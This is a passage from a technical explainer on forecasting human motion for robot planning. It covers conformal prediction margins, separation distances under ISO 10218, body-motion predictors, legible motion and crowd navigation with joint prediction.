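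1. Choose the share α of trajectories for which the region may fail, such as 0.1.
2. Run the predictor on *N* held-out trajectories. Score each one by the largest distance between the forecast and the person's actual position at any moment up to the horizon.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number *k*, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

4. Draw a circle with this radius around every forecast position. Together, the circles form a tube around the forecast trajectory.

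The half-brackets mean rounding up. With *N* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, the robot adds 0.8 m to its usual clearance, so a robot that must stay 0.5 m from people would plan to stay 1.3 m from each forecast position.

The method works because, if the next person's trajectory is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than 0.8 m.

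By the same reasoning, a 99% tube requires at least 99 held-out trajectories and a 99.9% tube at least 999. With fewer, *k* is larger than *N* and the only valid radius is infinite.

Scoring each trajectory by its largest error makes the guarantee apply to the whole trajectory. If the robot instead calibrated each of 12 time steps separately at 90%, the chance that the person stays inside the region at every step could be far below 90%, because different trajectories might leave it at different steps. An early planner of this kind, in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), divided the permitted failure rate among the time steps. With 12 steps and α = 0.1, each step would need a region that contains the person 99.2% of the time, which may be much larger than necessary.

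Using the largest error also makes the tube too wide at the start of the horizon, because the largest error usually comes near the end. A developer can correct this by dividing each error by the typical error at that time step before taking the largest. The typical errors have to come from separate data, or the argument about ranks no longer holds.

Conformal prediction can correct badly calibrated probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied it to highway traffic forecasts with a target of 95%, and the share of true positions that fell inside the predicted regions then closely matched the target. But conformal prediction doesn't improve the forecast itself, so if the predictor is poor, the regions may have the right coverage and still be too wide to use. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also object that it doesn't improve the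 underlying uncertainty estimates, and that many pedestrian datasets are too small to set part of the data aside for calibration.

### What the 90% means

The guarantee assumes that the new trajectory and the held-out ones are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change how probable the data are. In practice, they have to come from the same mix of people, places and conditions. The assumption fails if the held-out trajectories are ninety-nine walks by one nurse and the new one is a visitor's, or if they were recorded before a corridor was closed and the new one afterwards. It can also fail when the robot's behaviour changes, if people react to the change.

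Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose 80% of the people in a hospital are staff and visitors who walk steadily, and the tube contains 98% of their trajectories. The other 20% are patients who often stop or turn round, and the tube contains only 58% of their trajectories. The overall figure is still 90%. The probability that the tube contains the trajectory of the patient now in front of the robot might be 58% or lower, which cannot be inferred from the guarantee. Calibrating separately for patients would help if the robot can recognize them and has enough recordings of them.

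The 90% is also an average over the sets of recordings that the developer might have collected. With 99 trajectories, one particular set typically gives a tube that works between about 84% and 95% of the time. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter version that holds with high confidence for the set actually collected. It replaces α with

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

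where δ is the chance that the set was an unlucky one. With 1,000 trajectories, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the robot takes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. With 99 trajectories the formula gives a negative number, so this version cannot be used at all. It needs at least 150.

A tube also doesn't limit how far outside it a person may go. If a robot passes 200 people a day with 90% tubes, about 20 of them will leave their tubes at some point. Most will not touch the robot, because they may move away from it or leave the tube only slightly, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a large error toward the robot. The guarantee also covers only one person at a time, so if five people are nearby and their errors are independent, all five stay inside their tubes only 59% of the time. The developer can avoid this by using the largest error of anyone in a scene as that scene's score.

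Some robots recalibrate as they operate, so that the margin can follow changes in people's behaviour. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) widens the margin after every miss and narrows it a little after every success. With a target of 10% misses, the margin might grow by 9 cm after a miss and shrink by 1 cm after a success, so these changes cancel out when one forecast in ten misses. An extra term widens the margin faster if misses accumulate. The robot keeps a separate margin for each time step of the forecast because it has to wait longer to find out whether the later steps were right.

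This removes the need for exchangeability, but the guarantee is weaker. It limits only the long-run share of misses, so they could all come in one crowded half-hour, and it covers only the first step of the forecast. The margins were also less accurate further ahead. In a test with changing conditions, the typical gap between the margin and the actual error grew from 0.02 m at one step ahead to 0.46 m at twelve.

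Margins that grow without limit can stop a robot from moving. In a simulated crowd of eight people, an older adaptive method repeatedly produced infinite margins, and the robot using it reached the goal in 20% of runs. The robot using CoCoNav's calibration always reached the goal and took half as long, but it came too close to somebody in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for the older method. With so few runs, that last difference may be chance.

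### Which uses a given error permits

How much forecast error is acceptable depends on the space available. In a hospital corridor 2.4 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide and a person 0.5 m wide pass with their centres 1.85 m apart if they keep to opposite walls. They would touch at 0.55 m, so the robot can allow for an error of up to 1.3 m. With a conformal margin of 0.8 m, the robot can pass someone who is forecast to stay on the far side. If the margin is above 1.3 m, it cannot certify any pass in this corridor.

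The table compares this limit with errors from recorded data. The first row uses predictors that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested, and leaves out one scene that had too little training data. The other two rows use the best map of dynamics from Zhu and colleagues.

| Time ahead | Average error at the end | What the forecast can support |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s | 0.4–1.5 m | Passing with a certified margin in wide spaces, and sometimes in a corridor |
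| 20 s | 5.8 m | Choosing which side of a large hall to cross |
| 60 s | 11.2 m | Choosing between routes that are well over 11 m apart |

These are averages, and a margin that covers 90% of errors has to be larger. If the errors at 60 s follow a typical pattern of many small errors and a long tail of large ones, the 90th percentile is about 25 m. A tube of that radius would be 50 m across and would block every route through the 40 m corridor.

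Developers therefore cannot use a 60 s forecast to certify clearance, however carefully they calibrate it. Conformal prediction would give a valid margin, but one that no robot could plan around. Even at shorter horizons, caution lengthens the robot's route. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) reports simulations in which a 4.8 s forecast led to a long, conservative path.

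The same 60 s forecast can still be useful for choosing a route. If it predicts that most of the crowd will be in the east aisle, and the west aisle is 40 m away, an error of 11 m rarely changes which aisle is better. When it does, the robot loses some time but nobody gets hurt, because a separate short-range check controls how close it comes to people. For this use, the forecast needs to be right often enough to save time overall, and its probabilities need to be roughly calibrated so that the robot can weigh a likely delay against a longer route.

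## Planning the robot's actions with a forecast

To use a forecast, a robot repeats a short cycle, usually several times a second:

1. It forecasts where each person nearby will be at every moment up to the horizon, with a prediction set around each position.
2. It generates possible plans and discards any that come too close to a prediction set.
3. It picks the cheapest remaining plan, where the cost may include time, energy and jerky movement.
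4. It carries out the first step of that plan, takes new measurements and starts again.

For one person, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_T} J(r_1,\dots,r_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r_t - \hat p_t \rVert \ge d + m_t \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here *J* is the cost of the plan, r_t is the robot's planned position at time *t*, and p̂_t is the person's forecast position. The distance between their centres when they touch is *d*, and m_t is the radius of the prediction set.

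In the 2.4 m hospital corridor, *d* is 0.55 m and the conformal margin is 0.8 m. Suppose the robot forecasts that a visitor will walk along the right-hand wall. Staying in the middle would leave 0.4 m to spare, which is less than the margin, so the robot rejects that plan. Moving to the left-hand wall would leave 1.3 m to spare and delay the robot by one second. Waiting in a doorway would also be safe but would delay it by eight seconds, so the robot starts to move left. Half a second later, the visitor drifts 0.6 m towards the middle. Under the new forecast, moving left would leave only 0.7 m to spare, so the robot switches to waiting in the doorway.

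The robot acts only on the nearest part of each forecast, but it needs the rest to avoid passing the last doorway where it could wait.

In *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Context-Aware Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finean, Petrović and colleagues (2022) ran this cycle on a real Toyota service robot with its own camera. The software picks out people in the images, infers where they are heading and predicts their paths. It then builds a separate map of obstacles for each moment of the plan, with the people in their predicted positions. In one test, a person walked towards the robot as it crossed a room to put an object on a table. The robot moved out of the person's path in advance and then continued to the table.

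### Why a safe stop must always be available

Any part of this cycle can fail. The person may leave the prediction set, or the camera may lose sight of them. The robot may also find no plan that keeps enough clearance, which often happens in crowds.

The planner can also run out of time. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) controls a robot arm by solving a planning problem 500 times a second. The solver missed its deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. After a miss, the arm repeats its previous command. If no safe movement exists, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

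A safer arrangement is to plan the stop before starting to move. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use a program called SARA shield, which works like this:

1. It takes the next step of the robot's intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop.
2. It computes all the space the arm will pass through, and all the space the person's body could occupy, until the arm has stopped.
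3. If the two do not overlap, the arm carries out the step. If they do, the arm continues with the last movement that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

Because the arm starts at rest and every approved movement ends at rest, it always has a safe stop available, whatever the planner proposes next. This guarantee depends on how accurately the system estimates where the person could be. It also covers only contact with a moving arm, so a person can still walk into a stopped arm.

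The same kind of check can help while a robot is learning. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes an arm that learned a task in simulation alongside recorded human movements. A safety layer stopped the arm whenever the arm might not be able to halt before the person came within its range. The arm also learned a better policy, because dangerous collisions no longer ended its practice runs early.

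A two-legged robot cannot always stop on command, because it may fall on someone if it freezes mid-stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. The researchers could therefore give only a worst-case figure based on measured stops, not a certified safe distance.

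### Speed and separation monitoring

Industrial robots can work near people under a rule that needs no forecast of what anyone intends. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot has to stay far enough from a person to stop before they meet, even if the person walks straight towards it. The minimum distance, called the protective separation distance, is

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

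*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines v_h as the speed at which the person approaches and v_r as the speed at which the robot approaches. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s is the time it takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. *C* allows for how far a hand or body can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

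In one example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s and stops in 0.3 s. If it brakes at a constant rate, its stopping distance is half its speed times its stopping time.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
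| Allowances (*C*, Z_d and Z_r) | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

This is a realistic figure. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated 1.17 m from measurements of a real robot.

The robot can let people come closer by slowing down. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, it needs only 0.69 m of separation, and as its speed approaches zero this distance falls to 0.36 m. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, using a laser scanner to monitor two zones around the robot. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

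The required distance depends heavily on the assumed walking speed, so this assumption is worth checking early when assessing a robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives v_h as 1.6 m/s unless the system monitors the person's speed. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors, uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the total in the table to 1.25 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small, and calculated a distance of 0.35 m. At 1.6 m/s, the same robot would need 0.53 m.

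The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that many papers still cite for it. In February 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). Speed and separation monitoring is now in clause 5.14.5. The distance calculation is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, add that the new edition ties the rule more closely to functional safety, the reliability of the safety electronics and software.

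The standard excludes healthcare, household products and service robots in places open to the public, so it would not apply to the delivery robot in the hospital corridor. It also does not cover the hazards of a mobile base driving around with an arm mounted on it.

### Can a learned forecast replace the worst case?

On present evidence, a learned forecast can make an industrial robot stop less often, but it should not replace the worst-case assumption. The potential gain is large. In the example above, if the person were certain to stay seated, the robot would need 0.45 m of separation instead of 1.09 m.

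A forecast is safest when used outside the safety system. The planner in *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) predicts where the person will move and where the separation rule would slow the robot down, and it includes those delays when comparing plans. If a worker is about to reach into the left-hand bin, for example, the robot might empty the right-hand one first. A separate safety controller still enforces the speed limit using the actual distance to the person, so a wrong forecast can delay the robot without making it less safe, as with the drone in *HumanHalo*.

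Parma and colleagues include a simple forecast in the safety calculation. Their controller measures a person's velocity and acceleration and projects the person's movement over the fraction of a second the arm would need to stop. It then limits the arm's motion according to how close the person and the arm would come during the stop. The standard controller they compared it with always assumes that the person is approaching at 1.6 m/s, even when the person is walking away.

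In 15,000 seconds of simulation with recorded human movements, the standard controller completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task and the new one completed 789. However, the new controller could also steer the arm around the person, while the standard one could only slow down or stop on a fixed path. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the forecast. Another version with more freedom to swerve completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of its target points, compared with 93%, and swung into the operator's workspace.

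Parma and colleagues describe their method as mathematically guaranteed to be safe, but in tests on a real arm, the predicted separation sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person's motion changed faster than the controller had estimated and the arm could not reverse in time. The researchers suggest a larger allowance, which would lose some of the time the method saves.

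Thumm and colleagues replaced the worst-case speed with a learned forecast. Their network predicts the positions of 13 body joints up to 0.4 s ahead, and conformal prediction puts a sphere around each one, with a target coverage of 99.99%. The resulting sets had a typical volume of 0.09 m³, compared with 0.69 m³ (7.6 times as much) when the body was assumed to move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.

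To estimate the danger, they took the forecasts in which at least one joint had left its sphere and placed them at random around a simulated robot, 265 billion times. Four placements led to a dangerous contact. When they used the network's own uncertainty estimates instead of conformal margins, the number rose to 24,722.

From the four contacts they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 120 years of continuous operation. This is just below 10⁻⁶, the limit for performance level d, a reliability class that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. But the test conditions were favourable:

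- The person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion, somebody who spends the whole hour there faces about 26 times as much, well above the limit.
- The researchers calibrated the margins on recordings of one person and tested them on recordings of one other.
- They left out movements faster than 2 m/s, so that the comparison with the worst-case model would be valid.

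Thumm and colleagues call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. The standard also requires protection against hardware and software faults, and their system has no backup if a component fails. In every case they tested on a real robot arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it.

Computing a forecast also takes time, about 66 milliseconds in their case. If a safety check has to wait that long for new information, the person and robot in the earlier example come 0.17 m closer together. To be worth using, a forecast has to reduce the safety distance by more than 0.17 m.

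European law will also require an outside body to assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). It does not ban learned safety components, and its wording may not cover networks that stop learning before installation.

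### Forecasting arms and bodies at a shared bench

A robot sharing a bench with a person has to forecast the positions of the person's hands and elbows rather than a single point on the floor. A hand moving at 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m of its starting point after one second, an area that covers most benches. A useful forecast therefore has to predict a much smaller region than this worst case.

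Average errors are already small. Liu and colleagues, whose kitchen results appeared earlier, also tested their network on recordings from factory assembly lines and of people interacting with a four-legged robot. One second ahead, the average joint error was 47 mm in the kitchen, 79 mm in the factory and 100 mm with the four-legged robot. The best rival network's error was within a millimetre of theirs in both the kitchen and the factory, so the choice among leading networks makes little difference to a robot that keeps 20 cm of allowances.

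Adding the robot's movements to the input helped some networks and harmed others, even though people move around the robot. In the factory, one network's error at one second fell from 94 to 84 mm, while another's rose from 88 to 120 mm. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to designs that do not properly model the interaction, so the extra information acts as noise.

For repetitive work, a much simpler method may be enough. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Falqueto, Basei and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for predicting motion 2 s ahead, using recordings of assembly work. The simplest one groups past gestures into 100 clusters, finds the clusters closest to the current gesture, and predicts that the worker will finish it in the typical way.

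| Predictor | Average joint error | Error exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 72 mm | 182 mm |
| TransFusion (diffusion network) | 101 mm | 251 mm |
| Graph-Mixer (graph network) | 111 mm | 344 mm |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the neural networks, which saw only 0.2 s of past movement, whereas Liu and colleagues gave their network about 2 s. Clustering would probably do badly when a worker does something new, such as catching a falling part. Even on familiar gestures, one error in twenty was larger than 18 cm, which would use up nearly all of the 0.2 m of allowances in the worked example.

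For planning, good margins can matter more than a slightly lower average error. Thumm and colleagues' network had an average error of 69 mm at 0.4 s, compared with 57 mm for the best rival and 88 mm for assuming that the person stays still. They attribute the higher error than the rival's partly to tracking fewer joints. Training the network to estimate its own uncertainty also raised its error from 62 to 69 mm, but those estimates let the robot draw a tight sphere around a joint it could see well and a wide one around a hidden joint.

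No single predictor is best at every horizon. Lasota (2019), in *Robust Human Motion Prediction for Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system that learns from recordings which predictors to combine at each horizon. The system made smaller errors on three sets of human movements, including factory work at a table and walking around a car-assembly station.

### What people gained in experiments

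The best-known measurement of the benefit is more than ten years old. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people carry out a task with a real robot that planned its movements around them, and with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot:

- people finished 5.57% sooner, which would save about half a minute on a ten-minute task;
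- they were idle 2.96% less, and the robot 17.3% less;
- they and the robot moved at the same time 19.9% more;
- the distance between them was 15.1% greater.

People also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, which kept its distance and still saved a little time. The experiment compared two complete planning methods, so it does not show how much a better forecast would help.

Forecasting can also slow the work down. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), ten people lined up parts for a real robot arm to push together. The robot tracked each person's wrist to estimate whether they wanted it to keep working alone or to let them guide it by hand after a failed push. Participants also tried a robot that only worked alone and one they had to guide throughout.

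| Robot | Time per trial | Average force from the person | Assembly failures per trial | Felt safety (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, no correction possible | 103 s | – | 1.84 | 4.1 |
| Guided by hand throughout | 64 s | 9.4 N | 0 | 4.3 |
| Infers intention | 171 s | 1.3 N | 0 | 3.4 |
| Infers intention and checks for mistakes | 167 s | 1.0 N | 0 | 3.7 |

The robots that inferred intentions saved people most of the physical effort but took more than two and a half times as long as the hand-guided robot. Some of the delay was deliberate. The robot treated a part as ready only after its estimate had stayed above 80% for two seconds, to avoid reacting to a hand that was just passing by.

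People felt less safe with these robots, apparently because of wrong forecasts. Almost once per trial, the self-checking robot wrongly concluded that the person wanted to guide it and moved towards them. One participant described such an approach as unsafe. The robot was designed to notice this mistake and back off, and people gave it the highest ratings for trust and satisfaction. With only ten participants, though, many of the smaller differences between the robots could be due to chance.

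A robot can also use forecasts to choose the order of its tasks. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) tested task planners designed to coordinate with a worker. The worker and robot were less than 0.4 m apart in under 1% of measurements, about the same share as the camera's false detections. People rated the planners differently on fluency, interruptions and overall satisfaction, but not on safety or idle time.

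Joint carrying depends even more on forecasts, because each partner feels every movement the other makes. In *Long-horizon prediction for human-robot collaboration*, Ng (2023) trained robots on recordings of two people carrying a table round obstacles. One model captured the different ways people moved but could not accurately predict whole sequences of actions. A later model based its plans on the partner's past actions and achieved high success rates with real people. This is evidence that forecasting can make joint carrying work, but not that it saves time.

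The largest gains come from simulation. In the simulation where Parma and colleagues found a nineteen-fold increase in laps, the person was a recording that could not react to the arm. Lasota's thesis demonstrated forecasting and planning together on a real robot that delivered engine parts, but measured the gains in safety and efficiency only in simulation. Falqueto and colleagues have so far tested their forecasts in planning only in preliminary simulations. A factory manager considering such a system should expect a gain closer to Lasota and Shah's 5.57% than to a nineteen-fold increase.

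### Legible motion

People at the bench are also forecasting the robot. Legible motion is movement that a robot plans so that someone watching can tell early what it is going to do. Predictable motion is different: it is the movement a person would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. In the notation of the noisy-rational model, with ξ for the robot's movement and *g* for its goal,

$$\text{predictable: } \max_{\xi} P(\xi \mid g) \qquad \text{legible: } \max_{\xi} P(g \mid \xi_{\text{early}})$$

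where ξ_early is the part of the movement that the watcher has seen so far.

If a robot wants the left-hand of two cups that stand side by side, the predictable movement is a straight reach. But the first half of that reach looks much like a reach for the right-hand cup. If it is only 1.2 times as likely when the robot wants the left-hand cup as when it wants the right-hand one, a watcher who began with even odds is now 55% sure that the robot wants the left-hand cup. If the robot instead swings out to the left, and that movement is four times as likely for the left-hand cup, the watcher is 80% sure and can already reach for the right-hand cup.

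In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested this with people and robots working together. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Purely functional motion, planned only to reach the goal without collisions, could harm coordination, and it lowered both the team's efficiency and people's opinion of the robot.

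Legible motion usually takes a longer path, so a robot should use it only when somebody nearby needs to know its goal. The longer path wastes time if the worker is looking away or already knows which cup the robot will take. The motion also has to pass the same safety checks as any other movement, since swinging out to the left may bring the arm closer to someone standing there.

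## When people react to the robot

A robot plans around its forecast of what nearby people will do, but its plan also affects what they do. The usual planning cycle updates the forecast after people react, but chooses each plan as if nobody will react to it.

### Why perfect forecasts can still freeze a robot

Suppose two visitors walk side by side down the middle of the 2.4 m hospital corridor, towards a robot. Each is 0.5 m wide and there is 0.3 m between them, which leaves 0.55 m on either side. The robot is 0.6 m wide. If it correctly forecasts that they will keep walking straight, it finds no way through and waits. But if it had moved to one wall and kept coming slowly, the visitors would probably have drifted 0.25 m towards the other wall, leaving a gap of 0.8 m.

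*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once a crowd is complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, which can also be dangerous. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reports a run in a cafeteria where a robot whose planner assumed no cooperation from people hit a wall while moving to make way for them.

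Uncertainty is an obvious suspect, because prediction sets widen with the horizon until they cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to unfreeze robots with better forecasts of each person. Trautman's thesis shows that even perfect ones are not enough. Suppose the robot knows the exact path that each of *n* people will take, and let *c* be the cost of its own path *r*, counting length and a penalty for collisions. Every extra person takes up some of a fixed floor area, so the cheapest remaining path gets more expensive as *n* grows, until no acceptable path is left. A robot with uncertain forecasts cannot do better on average:

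$$\min_{\pi}\; E\big[c(\pi, h_1,\dots,h_n)\big] \;\ge\; E\Big[\min_{r}\; c(r, h_1,\dots,h_n)\Big]$$

The left side is the average cost of the best policy π that must act on uncertain forecasts. The right side is the average cost for a robot that knows everyone's paths, h_1 to h_n, in advance.

The argument holds only if people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does, but real pedestrians react to others. Recordings in the thesis show people walking shoulder to shoulder until they see someone coming the other way, then adjusting their paths to let that person through. In the corridor, the robot helps make its own forecast come true by waiting, because the visitors have no reason to move aside for a robot that has stopped.

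### Forecasting the robot and the people together

Trautman's remedy is joint prediction, in which the robot counts as one more walker and the software forecasts everybody's movements together, including the robot's own:

$$p(r,h_1,\dots,h_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \psi(r,h_1,\dots,h_n)\; p(r\mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(h_i\mid z)$$

Here *z* is everything the robot has observed so far. The separate forecasts are the same as before, and ψ ties them together. It is the product of one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

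$$1 - a\,e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two walkers, *a* is the strength of the effect, and ℓ sets how far apart they try to stay. With *a* = 0.99 and ℓ = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.99 when they are 1.5 m apart and 0.09 when they are 0.2 m apart, so futures in which two walkers nearly touch become very improbable. The robot then follows its own path in the most probable joint future.

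Say the separate forecasts give the visitors a 70% chance of walking straight on and a 30% chance of moving aside. They give the robot, which has a delivery to make, an 80% chance of advancing. Suppose ψ makes it a hundred times less likely that the robot advances while the visitors walk straight on, and leaves the other combinations alone. The joint forecast is then:

| | Robot advances | Robot waits |
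|---|---|---|
| Visitors walk straight on | 1% | 31% |
| Visitors move aside | 54% | 13% |

The robot advances, because the most probable joint future is one where the visitors make room.

The people may not make room. If they are deep in conversation and still walking straight ahead two seconds later, the separate forecast that they will continue straight might rise to 95%. The most probable joint future, at 77%, is then that they keep going and the robot waits. Trautman says his robot behaved in much the same way, going around people who did not yield.

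The gap closes by 4.8 m in those two seconds, and a robot moving at 1 m/s needs roughly another 1.1 m of separation to stop safely. It can therefore count on cooperation only while the visitors are at least 6 m away. The check that stops the robot should not assume any cooperation, because some people, such as a porter pushing a bed, cannot yield.

A cruder approach forecasts people's movements given the robot's path and assumes that they will all give way. Trautman rejects this because it treats the robot as if it controlled the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

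To test joint prediction, Trautman ran a robot through a busy dining hall at Caltech 488 times, using several planners. Trautman and Patel reproduce the results for three of the planners in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. A run counted as safe if the robot could get through the crowd without a collision.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 126 | 63% |
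| Joint forecasts, without inferring goals | 89 | 28% |
| Joint forecasts, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The comparison is biased towards the best planner because more of its runs took place when the hall was quiet. Reweighting its results to the crowd densities that the separate planner faced gives about 32% unsafe runs, so joint forecasting roughly halved the rate of unsafe runs rather than cutting it by two-thirds. In the two densest bands, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all five of the best planner's runs were unsafe. Six people who drove the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density.

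Joint prediction also takes far more computing. Trautman and Patel point out that the number of joint futures grows exponentially with both the number of walkers and the number of steps. If five walkers can each move in eight directions at each of ten steps, there are 8^50 joint futures, which is more than 10^45. A planner can examine only a tiny sample of these and may miss the one where everyone gets through.

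Trautman wrote ψ by hand, and it captures little more than the tendency to keep apart. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) instead learns the interaction from recordings of pedestrians. Its model counts the people in each square of a grid around a walker and predicts the walker's velocity from those counts and the likely goal. It predicted pedestrians' movements better than a leading earlier method at longer horizons. But the recordings show people reacting only to other people, so using the model for a robot means assuming that pedestrians will treat the robot like another pedestrian.

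A robot can also learn to move through crowds without explicitly forecasting what anyone will do. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a network that turns a laser scan, the robot's speed and its goal directly into a velocity. Dense crowds can also hide the walls and corners a robot uses to work out where it is, so when their robot gets lost, it heads for a spot with many distinctive corners. The drawback of such a network is that a safety assessor has no forecast to check.

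### Planning through the person's response

Drivers face a version of the corridor problem whenever they merge into heavy traffic. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) says that the traditional approach treats other drivers as moving obstacles, which makes a car physically safe but defensive and opaque. Such a car may wait a long time to merge, because it waits for a gap that doesn't require another driver to make room.

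Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car plan through the other driver's response. For each plan the car could follow, the software works out the driver's best reply. It then chooses the plan whose reply leaves the car best off. One optimisation sits inside another:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

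Here *x* is the current situation, and u_R and u_H are the actions of the robot car and the human driver over the next few seconds. R_R and R_H are their rewards, which score how well things go for each. In this leader–follower model, the car commits to its actions first and the driver only responds. This avoids the endless regress of two robots at a doorway, each forecasting the other.

Suppose the car can merge ahead of a driver or wait and merge behind, which takes 4 s longer. If it merges ahead, the driver can brake, losing 1 s, or carry on and cause a crash, which counts as a loss of 1,000 s for both. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle forecasts constant speed, so it merges behind. A planner that accounts for the driver's response to the merge predicts that the driver will brake, so it merges ahead.

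The same optimisation produced behaviour that nobody had programmed. A car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. Sadigh and colleagues report that, in a user study, the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned. This is influence because the car changes the driver's behaviour to raise its own reward.

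The weak point is the model of the driver. Sadigh and colleagues allow for mistakes by using the noisy-rational model with β = 1. In the merging example, the driver's penalty is 999 s larger for carrying on than for braking, so the model gives carrying on a probability near zero. But drivers fail to brake because they are looking at a phone, and the size of the penalty has no effect on a driver who has not seen the car. If one driver in 200 fails to brake, the average penalty for merging ahead is 5 s, compared with 4 s for waiting. The car should merge ahead only if fewer than one driver in 250 would fail to brake.

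The car can also act to find out what sort of driver it is dealing with. In related work, Sadigh and colleagues added a reward for reducing uncertainty about the driver:

$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The belief *b* is a probability distribution over the driver's internal state, such as attentive or distracted. The entropy *H* measures how uncertain that belief is, and λ sets how much the car's own goal counts. Before entering the lane, a car planning this way might edge towards it and watch whether the driver slows down.

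Planning is harder when the robot must account for the responses of a crowd. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, notes that earlier models of this kind had represented the interaction between one robot and one person, and that it was unclear whether they would extend to more people.

### How reactions break a conformal guarantee

The guarantee of split conformal prediction holds only while new trajectories are of the same kind as those used for calibration, and a robot can break this condition by changing its own plan. Suppose a hospital robot starts with a cautious 2 m margin and stays far from everyone. People walk straight on, and 90% of forecast errors are below 0.5 m. The robot then adopts a 0.5 m margin and passes much closer. Now people swerve by 0.7 m to avoid it, so most of them leave the region that was supposed to contain 90% of them.

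Collecting new data does not solve the problem, because the new errors require a wider margin, which changes the robot's plan and, in turn, how people walk. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

### Rehearsing reactions in a simulator

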